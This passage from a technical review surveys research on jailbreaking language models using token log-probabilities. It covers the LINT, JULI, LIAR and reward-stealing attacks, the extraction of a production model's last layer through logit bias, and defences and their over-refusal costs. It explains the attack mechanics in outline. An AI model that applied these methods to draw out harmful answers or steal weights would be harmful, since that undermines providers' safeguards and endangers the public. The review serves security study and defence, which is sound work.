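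Both defences suit a provider that runs the model on its own servers. A user who downloads the model can leave out the expert or the checks without changing any weights, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own defence. In SafeDecoding's formula, a user could also make α negative, which would favour the tokens that the expert avoids. Recovery training, by contrast, is part of the downloaded weights, so removing it takes some fine-tuning.

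### Measuring a refusal from the logits

An attack success rate shows whether answers ended in refusal or compliance, but not how close the model came to the opposite result. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, propose measuring that margin at the first token of the answer. They subtract the highest logit of any token that would begin compliance from the highest logit of any token that would begin a refusal. In the example above, where the odds of refusing are 99 to 1, the gap is 4.6. Safety training widened this gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of harmful prompts across three model families.

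The gap describes only the first token, so a refusal with a wide gap can still be shallow. Attackers can also use the gap, and the same paper uses it to search for text that closes it. A tester can measure the gap without full access if both tokens appear in the top-k list, because logprobs preserve the differences between logits.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) use a method called Temporal Logit Observability to follow a similar margin through the whole answer. At every step, they subtract the average score of a list of refusal words from the average score of a list of compliance words. They ran three attacks on four open models, with 60 harmful prompts for each pairing of attack and model. The first five tokens already carried much of the information about the outcome. When one successful and one failed attack were picked at random, the average margin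 over those tokens correctly identified the successful one 77% of the time.

The method can also distinguish between attacks with similar success rates. DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, succeeded 55.0% of the time against Llama and 58.3% against Qwen, but the margins followed different trajectories. A defence that catches one failure might therefore miss the other.

A rule that stops an answer early, based on when refusal words overtake compliance words, reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions. The effect varied widely between attacks, though. Against Mistral, the rule cut DeepInception's success rate from 80% to zero but GCG's only from 56.7% to 53.3%. It had no effect on any model when the attack built up its context over several turns.

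The method needs either full logits or the logprobs of every word on its lists, and Park and colleagues state that ordinary top-k output is not enough. A provider can therefore monitor its own model this way, but an outside auditor usually cannot. The fixed word lists are another limitation. The margin agreed with a measure taken from the models' internal states in 10 of the 12 combinations, and they attribute the disagreement in the other two to how one model expresses refusal.

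### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so in principle it can reconsider. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether this thinking affects the decision to refuse. They gave 1,946 prompts to four open models, sampling five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the thinking did affect the decision.

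The team looked closely at 32 prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could reliably lead to opposite results. For the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

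In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that whether a model refuses is often settled early, in all four open models they tested. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal state at the first thinking token predicted eventual refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, although the token itself revealed almost nothing. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Of the apparent switches between refusing and complying in the text, 71% to 92% had no measurable effect on the answer. Turning thinking on did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

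The two studies are compatible, since a prompt can make refusal likely before any reasoning appears, while the start of the reasoning decides the less certain cases. Both suggest that the weak point has moved from the first words of the answer to the start of the reasoning.

Refusals may also be vulnerable at the end of a model's reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied some of the same distilled models and instead found a sharp drop at the first generated token. The two teams measured the refusal signal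 differently, so neither result establishes a single point of failure.

Yang and colleagues showed that the way a model's thinking begins affects whether attacks succeed. Starting it with one safety-related token cut the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion one. Their defence, SafeToken, replaces that token with a trained list of numbers and lowered the rates further, to 4.8% and 2.2%. But the smaller model then refused 37.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 13.2%, and the larger one refused 11.6%, up from 5.2%. The GCG attack still succeeded against the larger model 25.3% of the time.

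Other defences for reasoning models have a similar drawback. Ri and colleagues retested nine of them on difficult prompts, both harmful and harmless. SafePath, in the version they tested, adds a short safety reminder at the start of the model's reasoning. The other three defences in the table retrain the model. ThinkSafe uses safety reasoning that the model wrote itself, RAPO uses pairs that favour reasoning suited to the level of risk, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 curated examples. All figures are percentages.

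| Model and defence | Harmful requests answered, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, SafePath | 86.9 | 68.2 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9 | 30.9 | 6.0 | 44.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, RAPO | 70.6 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 49.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 26.5 | 71.7 | 44.9 | 14.8 |

In most cases the defence made the model more likely to refuse requests of all kinds, but STAR-1 made gpt-oss less likely to. The original evaluations were more favourable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reported that on Qwen3 8B, the average of its harmful-answer and wrongful-refusal rates fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference, since Ri and colleagues deliberately left out the standard harmful requests that these models already handle well.

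Safety training can sharply increase wrongful refusals, even on a standard test. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions before safety training, 36.4% after STAR-1 and 41.2% after SafePath. With either method, the model refused every harmful request stated openly in a long text, but refused less reliably when it had to piece the request together from fragments.

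## Harmful answers drawn from an API's token probabilities

Weak-to-strong steering and emulated disalignment use a model's probabilities for all possible tokens, so researchers tested both on models they could download. A commercial API returns at most a short list of likely tokens. Two published attacks, LINT and JULI, drew harmful answers from closed models using only the five most likely tokens at each position. Both also needed the API to continue an answer that the attacker had partly written.

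### Forcing less likely tokens

*On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) describes a method called LINT. When a model refuses a question, LINT goes back to the sentence where the refusal begins and has the model write replacements that start with other tokens from its list of likely next tokens. A separate model picks the replacement that best answers the question, and the target model continues from there. If the target refuses again, LINT repeats the process. LINT needs only a ranking of the most likely tokens, not their probabilities.

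On open models, LINT considered the 1,000 most likely tokens. The JULI paper says LINT requires the top 500, and most of the tokens LINT chose were in that range. Across five models and 50 harmful questions, LINT succeeded on the first attempt 92% of the time. An answer took two or three interventions on average, and the models typically continued for 74 to 90 tokens after each one. This fits the evidence that a refusal depends mostly on how the answer begins.

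These success rates are more trustworthy than most. Two classifiers had to judge an answer harmful, and then at least two people checked that it was relevant, complete and clear, without a label showing which attack had produced it. The paper's authors did this checking themselves because they could not get ethical approval to show the material to outsiders. The conference's reviewers warned that this could bias the results in the attack's favour.

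Zhang and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models through an interface that continued the user's text and returned the top five tokens. The table compares them with Llama 2 70B under the same five-token limit. The last column shows the success rate when the attack also started the answer with a few compliant words.

| Model | Success with five tokens | Average requests | Success with a compliant opening |
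|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | not reported | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 76% | 36 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, September 2023 version | 76% | 33 | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 46% | 104 | 92% |

Cutting the list from 1,000 tokens to five reduced LINT's success on Llama 2 70B from 94% to 8%, but a compliant opening restored most of it. The OpenAI models were much more vulnerable with the same five-token list, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' greater knowledge. Weaker refusals would explain it equally well, and the paper gives no success rate for these models without the attack.

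### Five log-probabilities from Gemini

Wang and colleagues presented JULI at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It replaces LINT's trial and error with a small neural network that takes the target's logprobs as input at each step and adds a correction to them. The arithmetic resembles weak-to-strong steering, but the correction comes from one trained network instead of a pair of language models. The network has fewer than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target, and Wang and colleagues trained it on 100 harmful examples.

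A network this small cannot hold much harmful knowledge. When Wang and colleagues generated text from its corrections alone, they got gibberish. The harmful content comes from the target model, where the tokens of a harmful answer already rank highly. When several models were given the preceding part of such an answer, its next token was among their five most likely tokens more than 85% of the time.

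The paper tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AdvBench. Two automatic judges scored the answers, one using a common rubric from 1 to 5 and the other using a rubric from 0 to 5 that the team designed to be stricter. FLIP is an attack that disguises the text of the request and needs no probabilities.

| Attack | Flash, common judge | Flash, stricter judge | Pro, common judge | Pro, stricter judge |
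|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Compliant opening words | 2.09 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| FLIP | 3.13 | 1.33 | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| JULI | 2.52 | 1.74 | 4.19 | 3.19 |

The paper's abstract gives only the 4.19. JULI did much better on Pro than on Flash, while the other two attacks did about the same or worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that JULI benefits from a more capable target because it uses the target's own knowledge. If so, the risk from exposed probabilities would grow as models improve, but two models are too few to establish this.

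### Reading and controlling are separate permissions

In both attacks, the attacker sends the question with the answer so far, reads the likely next tokens, chooses one and sends the lengthened text back. JULI does this for every token, and LINT only where the model refuses. Without sending the text back, the attacker could see the likely tokens but could not change the answer. This limit restricted proxy-tuning to a single token on GPT-3.5.

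JULI needs the API to continue a partly written answer, both in training and in the attack. To train the network for a closed model, the attacker sends the API each successive portion of the example answers and records the likely next tokens. A provider that returned logprobs but always started a fresh reply would block both the training and the attack, but could still support uses such as classification.

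Prefilling the start of an answer without reading token probabilities is less effective. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, prefilling with compliant words scored 1.21 on the stricter scale, against 3.19 for JULI. The security company TrendAI tested the same approach on 11 models from four providers. According to its *Sockpuppeting*, every model that accepted the prefill was at least partly vulnerable, but the highest success rate was 15.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For three models, the API rejected the prefill.

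Token probabilities can help even an attacker who cannot directly control the model's answer, because they show whether a change to the prompt has brought the model closer to complying. *TASO* (2025), an attack that optimises the wording of prompts, assumes only that its user can send repeated prompts and read the logprobs of up to 20 tokens from OpenAI's API.

A list of top token probabilities may be long enough for an attack, which needs only one usable token at each step, but too short for an audit. Park and colleagues simulated a top-20 limit on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether their method of tracking refusals would still work. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal words and 1.5% to 2.6% of the compliance words that the method monitors appeared in the top 20.

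### The comparison on Llama 3

Wang and colleagues also compared attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model, so they could give each attack the access it needed. The table gives average scores on AdvBench.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Common judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| GCG | Weights | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| FLIP | Text only | 2.87 | 0.87 |
| Weak-to-strong | All probabilities and two small models | 2.38 | 1.26 |
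| LINT | Top 500 tokens | 3.77 | 2.25 |
| Emulated disalignment | All probabilities of the base and aligned models | 4.10 | 3.02 |
| JULI | All probabilities and part of the weights | 4.57 | 3.44 |
| JULI | All probabilities | 4.09 | 3.05 |
| JULI | Top five logprobs | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| LINT | Top five tokens | 1.98 | 0.93 |

The 1.26 for weak-to-strong steering looks very different from the 99% success rates in the method's original tests. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues steered with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter pairs in those tests. They also used a newer target model and a stricter judge, which does not count an answer as harmful merely because it lacks a refusal.

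Emulated disalignment's score of 3.02 is not directly comparable with the other scores because that attack steers the base model. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the aligned model's refusals withstand attack.

JULI's lead over emulated disalignment depends on access to the target's weights, because the version that scored 3.44 uses the target's output layer. With probabilities alone, the two attacks were level. Limiting JULI to the probabilities of five tokens lowered its score from 3.05 to 2.21, and on MaliciousInstruct from 2.83 to 1.67. The first drop is more than a quarter of the score, though Wang and colleagues call it "not significant". Small differences do mean little here, since in another test changing only the random starting values of JULI's network produced scores between 2.30 and 2.82.

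The network does not always work well on a related model. One trained on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 1.00 on AdvBench when applied to the 8-billion version, while a network trained on the 8-billion version scored 3.05. The gap was smaller on MaliciousInstruct, where the scores were 2.12 and 2.83. To get good results, an attacker may have to train a new network for each target, which means sending many more requests if the model is closed.

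The first of two experiments testing JULI against defences used the Llama 2 7B model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. Starting the response with compliant words scored 0.00 on this model. JULI, with access to the weights, scored 3.98, higher than its 3.50 on the ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model. JULI can override the model each time it starts to return to a refusal.

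The second defence was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful text. Against a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, JULI scored 2.35 with access to the weights. With five logprobs it scored 0.75, not far above the unattacked model's 0.41. Circuit breaking may protect a closed model better than an open one, although the experiment used only a simulated API.

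### How harmful is a harmful answer?

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual judges overrate harmfulness because they often give high scores to answers that merely agree to help or contain gibberish. Their stricter judge uses GPT-4 to rate how informative and practical an answer is. They checked it on 120 answers that two of the researchers had scored by hand.

| | Common judge | Stricter judge | Human raters |
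|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.88 | 1.88 | 1.48 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with human scores beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

(The last two figures in the final column compare the two raters with each other.)

Both judges ranked the answers in roughly the same order as people did, and the main difference was in how high the scores were. The common judge is therefore more useful for comparing answers than for deciding how dangerous they are.

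Part of the gap in the averages comes from the scales, since the common judge gives a refusal 1 and the stricter one gives it 0. Expressing each score as a share of its scale removes this effect. JULI's result on Gemini 2.5 Pro is then 80% of the maximum under the common judge and 64% under the stricter one, while FLIP's on Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 53% to 27%. The choice of judge can also change which method scores higher, as on Flash, where the common judge rated FLIP above JULI and the stricter one reversed the order.

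The hand-scored answers came only from JULI and from unattacked models, and all three models were small and open. The check therefore doesn't establish that the stricter judge is fair to FLIP or accurate on Gemini. The raters had also designed the judge. Under its rubric, an answer scores 3 if it does what the user asked but is too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm. An average of 3.19 can still include some much more detailed answers.

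Success rates that count every response without a refusal phrase as a success exaggerate even more. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both this kind of success rate and an average severity rating by GPT on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack learns a reward from an aligned model's responses to harmful requests, then reverses it during decoding. Qian, Zhou and colleagues tested it mainly on open models and extended it to GPT-4o using the logprobs its API returned. Some of their AdvBench results follow.

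| Target | Attack | Answers without refusal phrases | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | COLD-Attack | 73.3% | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward stealing | 85.2% | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | Reward stealing | 67.7% | 1.46 |

COLD-Attack, which optimises the prompt, apparently succeeded on almost three-quarters of the requests, but the average answer scored near the bottom of the severity scale. The same was true of reward stealing on Gemma. Judged by success rate alone, all three attacks would seem to have worked well.

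Even an accurate judge doesn't measure how much an answer adds to what a criminal could already find. LINT's reviewers asked why anyone would spend hours building an attack to get material that a web search might find in 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues replied that a model without working refusals can save criminals time, for example by writing fraudulent messages. That benefit depends on the quality of the answers, so the choice of judge becomes more important.

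### Best-of-many sampling needs only text

A provider that withholds every probability can still face attacks that use only the finished text. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents one called LIAR. GPT-2, a small language model, writes many natural-sounding additions to a harmful request. The attacker sends each version to the target and needs only one of them to work. Neither model needs further training.

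Choosing the best of *N* samples is a standard way to make a model's answers more helpful or harmless. Beetham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to text that GPT-2 adds to the attacker's prompts. They reward each addition for how well it draws out a harmful answer, and subtract the usual KL penalty for moving away from what GPT-2 would normally write. The ideal solution is again the reward-tilted distribution, but over GPT-2's additions instead of the target's answers. Sampling more additions has much the same effect as raising the steering weight.

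They derive a limit on how far the attack falls short of the best possible prompt writer:

shortfall ≤ *D* ÷ (*N* − 1)

where *D* is the KL divergence of the best possible prompt writer from GPT-2. The limit shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but it is too optimistic as a guide to plain success rates. Suppose that only one addition in a billion works. *D* is then about 20.7, so with 100 samples the formula would give a shortfall of at most 0.21. In reality, 100 samples would almost certainly all fail.

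The experiments used 104 requests from AdvBench. Across six open models, the average success rate was 32.7% with one attempt, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. If every request had the same chance of success, the rate with ten attempts would have been 98%. Some requests are therefore much harder than others, and repetition helps less once the easy ones have succeeded. The next table gives the results for newer models after 100 attempts.

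| Target | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.5% |

These rates probably overstate the harm. LIAR counts an attempt as successful if about the first 30 tokens of the answer contain no phrase from a list of refusals, so an answer that begins by complying but contains nothing useful still counts. When Beetham and colleagues checked 150 tokens instead, the rate for Vicuna 7B fell from 96.2% to 87.5%. The additions can also change a request into a more innocent one, which the target then answers.

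Other text-only attacks need few attempts. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo et al., 2026) reports that a simple prompting strategy consistently worked on almost all the leading models tested, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Withholding logprobs does not stop such attacks, though a provider that learns of a particular prompt can train its model to resist it.

### What withholding log-probabilities still gains

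The clearest benefit of withholding log-probabilities is that it removes an effective attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that logit-based methods may work less well through an API that returns only text. As a rough indication of the difference, JULI scored 3.19 on Gemini 2.5 Pro with five logprobs, while FLIP, the only text-only attack in that comparison, scored 1.38. A stronger text-only attack might have narrowed the gap.

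A provider that withholds logprobs also has to block indirect ways of getting them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a logit bias can let a user recover hidden logprobs with extra requests.

An attacker who sees only text does not always need more requests than one who sees token probabilities. JULI, which uses those probabilities, sends one request per token, so a 200-token answer takes 200 requests, and collecting training data from 100 answers of that length takes another 20,000. LIAR, a text-only attack, stops at 100 attempts per question. But a text-only attacker learns less from each failed attempt about what to try next, because a refusal looks the same whether the model nearly complied or was never close.

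Cost is a weak deterrent in either case. Generating a 200-token answer one token at a time, and resending the growing answer with each request, takes about 20,000 input tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that costs 20 cents, and the training data would cost about $20. Limits on the number of requests would be a bigger obstacle, and Beetham and colleagues name them as a practical weakness of LIAR.

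Repeated attempts also give a provider more chances to notice an attack. LIAR sends variations of the same harmful request, most of which a well-defended model refuses. JULI's requests are conspicuous too, because thousands of them ask for a single token and many contain a partly written harmful answer that an input filter could catch. Neither paper measured how soon a provider monitoring its accounts would detect the attack, so it is unknown how much those extra chances improve security.

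## The 2024 extraction of a production model's last layer

An API that returns only five log-probabilities per token may still expose the whole distribution, along with facts about the model that the provider keeps secret. Two teams independently showed this in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and 12 colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Finlayson and colleagues argued that customers could use the same leak to check on providers.

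### Why outputs reveal the last layer

A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. In gpt-oss, for example, 2,880 numbers determine 201,088 logits. Each logit is a sum of the same internal numbers, multiplied by fixed weights, so the logits cannot vary independently.

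Suppose a model has only one internal number, *h*, and a vocabulary of three tokens, "blue", "grey" and "green". Its last layer multiplies *h* by 2 for "blue", by 1 for "grey" and by 0 for "green". Each prompt produces a different *h*.

| *h* | Logprob of "blue" | Logprob of "grey" | Logprob of "green" | "Blue" minus "green" | "Grey" minus "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 | 2 | 1 |
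| 2 | −0.14 | −2.14 | −4.14 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | −2.41 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −2 | −1 |

The gap between "blue" and "green" is always twice the gap between "grey" and "green". On a three-dimensional graph, all possible sets of logits would lie on one straight line. Someone who saw only the logprobs could work out from this that the model has a single internal number. They would also learn the last layer's weights up to an unknown scale, because doubling every weight and halving every *h* would give the same outputs.

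No prompt can make "grey" the single most likely token in this model, because its logit always lies between the other two. Finlayson and colleagues point out that real models may also have such tokens, and that an outsider could use the leak to find them.

If a model has 4,096 internal numbers, its outputs lie in a 4,096-dimensional space inside a much larger one, which has a dimension for every token in the vocabulary. After 4,096 independent outputs, every further output is a weighted sum of those. An outsider can therefore find the model's width by collecting complete outputs for different prompts until new ones add no new direction. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so both teams used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each direction contributes. The width is the number of directions before the contributions drop sharply.

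Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models. Their estimate of the width was exact or off by one for five. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions. The same decomposition gives the weights of the last layer up to an unknown linear transformation, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the three-token example.

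### How two limited options exposed everything

This method needs the logits for every token in the vocabulary, which OpenAI's API did not return. But the API did return log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which together were enough to recover the full set.

Suppose an API shows only the top two logprobs. For the first row of the table, the user sees −0.41 for "blue" and −1.41 for "grey", while "green" is hidden. The user repeats the request with a bias of 10 on "green". "Green" now has a logprob of almost exactly 0 and "blue" has −8, so "green" leads "blue" by 8. Without the bias, "green" would trail "blue" by 2, so its original logprob was −2.41.

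The user can repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary. If the API returns five logprobs, one serves as the reference and each request reveals four others, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests for each position in the text. OpenAI's API made this harder by returning slightly different numbers for identical requests, possibly because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues found a way to tell the copies apart, but estimated that four copies would require about 133,000 requests per position.

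Hiding logprobs does not fully prevent extraction if users can still set a logit bias. A user can raise a token's bias until it just replaces the top token, and the bias needed equals the gap between their logits. In the best version of this attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, each logit took 3.7 requests on average, about 15 times as many as with five logprobs. They also showed that one visible logprob and a choice between two bias values would be enough, though the results were less precise.

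### What the teams extracted

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the widths they found. The costs are for API requests.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
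| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width is cheaper because it requires the logits of only slightly more tokens than the width itself. To protect OpenAI's weights, the team extracted the full layer only for ada and babbage, not for the other three models. According to the paper's abstract, extracting the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. That matches the estimate for the instruct version, but the chat version would cost about four times as much.

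OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for a later version, based on nearly 6,000 complete outputs collected in February 2024. The contributions dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. Finlayson's group guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have raised the measurement. The first reason is weak, because the widths of babbage-002 and gpt-oss are not powers of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

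They also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models with a width of 4,096. This estimate is even more speculative, and they noted that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model activated only some of its parameters at a time.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues discovered the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the affected providers in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable, because its API did not let users set a logit bias.

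Both companies restricted the combined use of logprobs and logit bias. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer soon reported that a bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer added that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five. Users could therefore see more logprobs directly, but could no longer use a bias to reveal those of tokens outside the top 20.

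This hurt legitimate users. The developer in the first thread had been using the bias to get the logprobs of chosen tokens, a method also used in the theory-of-mind study. Under the new rules, users could get a token's logprob only if the token was already among the most likely.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the changes made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. They had considered several alternatives:

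- Removing the logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but developers use it to control generated text and to imitate fine-tuning, as proxy-tuning does.
- A list of banned tokens would also stop it and would preserve some of those uses.
- Random noise in the logits could prevent extraction, but enough of it might make the model less useful.
- Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt would require the provider to track requests across all its users, since one attacker can open many accounts.

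Finlayson and colleagues doubted that high cost would protect models for long. The expensive part is finding the space in which a model's outputs lie, and outsiders need to do that only once. If they published the result, anyone could rebuild further complete outputs from a small fraction of the tokens, until the provider changed the last layer.

### The case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers might choose to keep the leak because it can help customers detect changes to a model. API customers cannot normally tell whether the provider has changed the model, which matters to a business that tested its product on the old version or a researcher trying to reproduce a result. The output space can serve as a signature because it depends on the exact weights of the last layer. In the team's test, an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model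 fitted that checkpoint's output space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

The signature could also show what kind of change a provider had made. If the logits change but the output space does not, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the last layer is different, as it would be after full fine-tuning. An auditor could use the signature to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. A match would be strong evidence, but the company could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly, so the lack of a match would prove little.

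A match is weaker evidence if someone has reason to fake it, because anyone who has recovered a model's output space can adjust another model's outputs to fit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed overall length just before the last layer, which places them on a sphere. The last layer then stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Outputs from four open models lay far closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other model's, even after the team adjusted them to fit the other models' output spaces.

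The team worked out the ellipse from outputs alone for a very small model, with a width of 64, but the computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would need about 69 billion times as much. A provider could give the ellipse to a trusted auditor, who could then verify outputs without seeing the prompts or the rest of the model.

A much simpler method is enough to detect changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the one-letter prompt "x", request one token of output and record the top logprobs. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the software averages each token's logprob within each of two periods and measures how far the averages moved. It then repeatedly shuffles the results between the periods to see how often chance alone would produce a shift that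 large.

The team tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the method scored 0.915, against 0.878 for testing the models on algebra questions and 0.670 for a statistical comparison of their written answers. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the comparison of answers.

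Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (individual models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, which they could not confirm independently. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where a customer might expect the published version to stay fixed. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains much of the imbalance. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

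This method doesn't identify the kind of change, as the output space might, but it needs neither a logit bias nor complete outputs. OpenAI's fix therefore removed the means of recovering the last layer while leaving users a good way to detect changes. The method does need logprobs, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a later method that works without logprobs. It searches for short prompts for which two first tokens are about equally likely. Almost any change to the model upsets that balance, and repeated sampling reveals it. This costs somewhat more than tracking logprobs, and Chauvin still asks providers to return them, especially for open-weight models and others where theft is not a concern.

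### Reading a model's numerical precision

Logprobs can leak information without a logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that 20 logprobs from a single response can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Providers often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory and computation, but rarely say so.

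A low-precision format can represent only certain values. Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.25, and an API returned logprobs of −0.37, −1.12 and −2.62. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, because softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. Adding 0.37 to each gives 0, −0.75 and −2.25, all multiples of 0.25. If the logits had been more precise, probably no constant would make all three fit, and with 20 logprobs a coincidence is extremely unlikely.

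In real formats the allowed values are unevenly spaced, but the search works the same way and takes milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini 2.0 models, and 16-bit logits in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Results from 100 prompts agreed at least 97% of the time for every model, but the team could not check them against the companies' records.

The 16-bit findings are stronger than the 32-bit ones, because the method reports 32 bits whenever no coarser format fits. That would also happen if a provider made a small 32-bit adjustment to low-precision logits before softmax. The method also identifies only the format of the logits, and other parts of the model may use different formats. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor, and adding a little random noise to the returned logprobs would stop it. But a customer could use the leak to detect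 an unannounced switch to a cheaper format.

### What the leak does not give

An outsider who extracts the last layer gets only a small part of the model, not a working copy. In the smallest Llama 1 model, that layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. The method relies on the layer being linear. The operations before it are nonlinear, so Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and left open whether such theft is a greater threat than distillation, which needs only ordinary outputs.

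The last layer doesn't produce harmful answers by itself. For steering, the more important result is that outsiders could rebuild the complete next-token distribution. Weak-to-strong steering and emulated disalignment both need that distribution, and a provider that returned only five logprobs might have assumed it had blocked both methods.

In practice, the number of requests would have been a serious obstacle. At 25,000 requests per token, a 200-token answer would take five million requests. An attacker who already knew the model's output space would need 160,000, based on Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of 800 per token. JULI needs only 200 because it works with the five logprobs that the provider intended to show.

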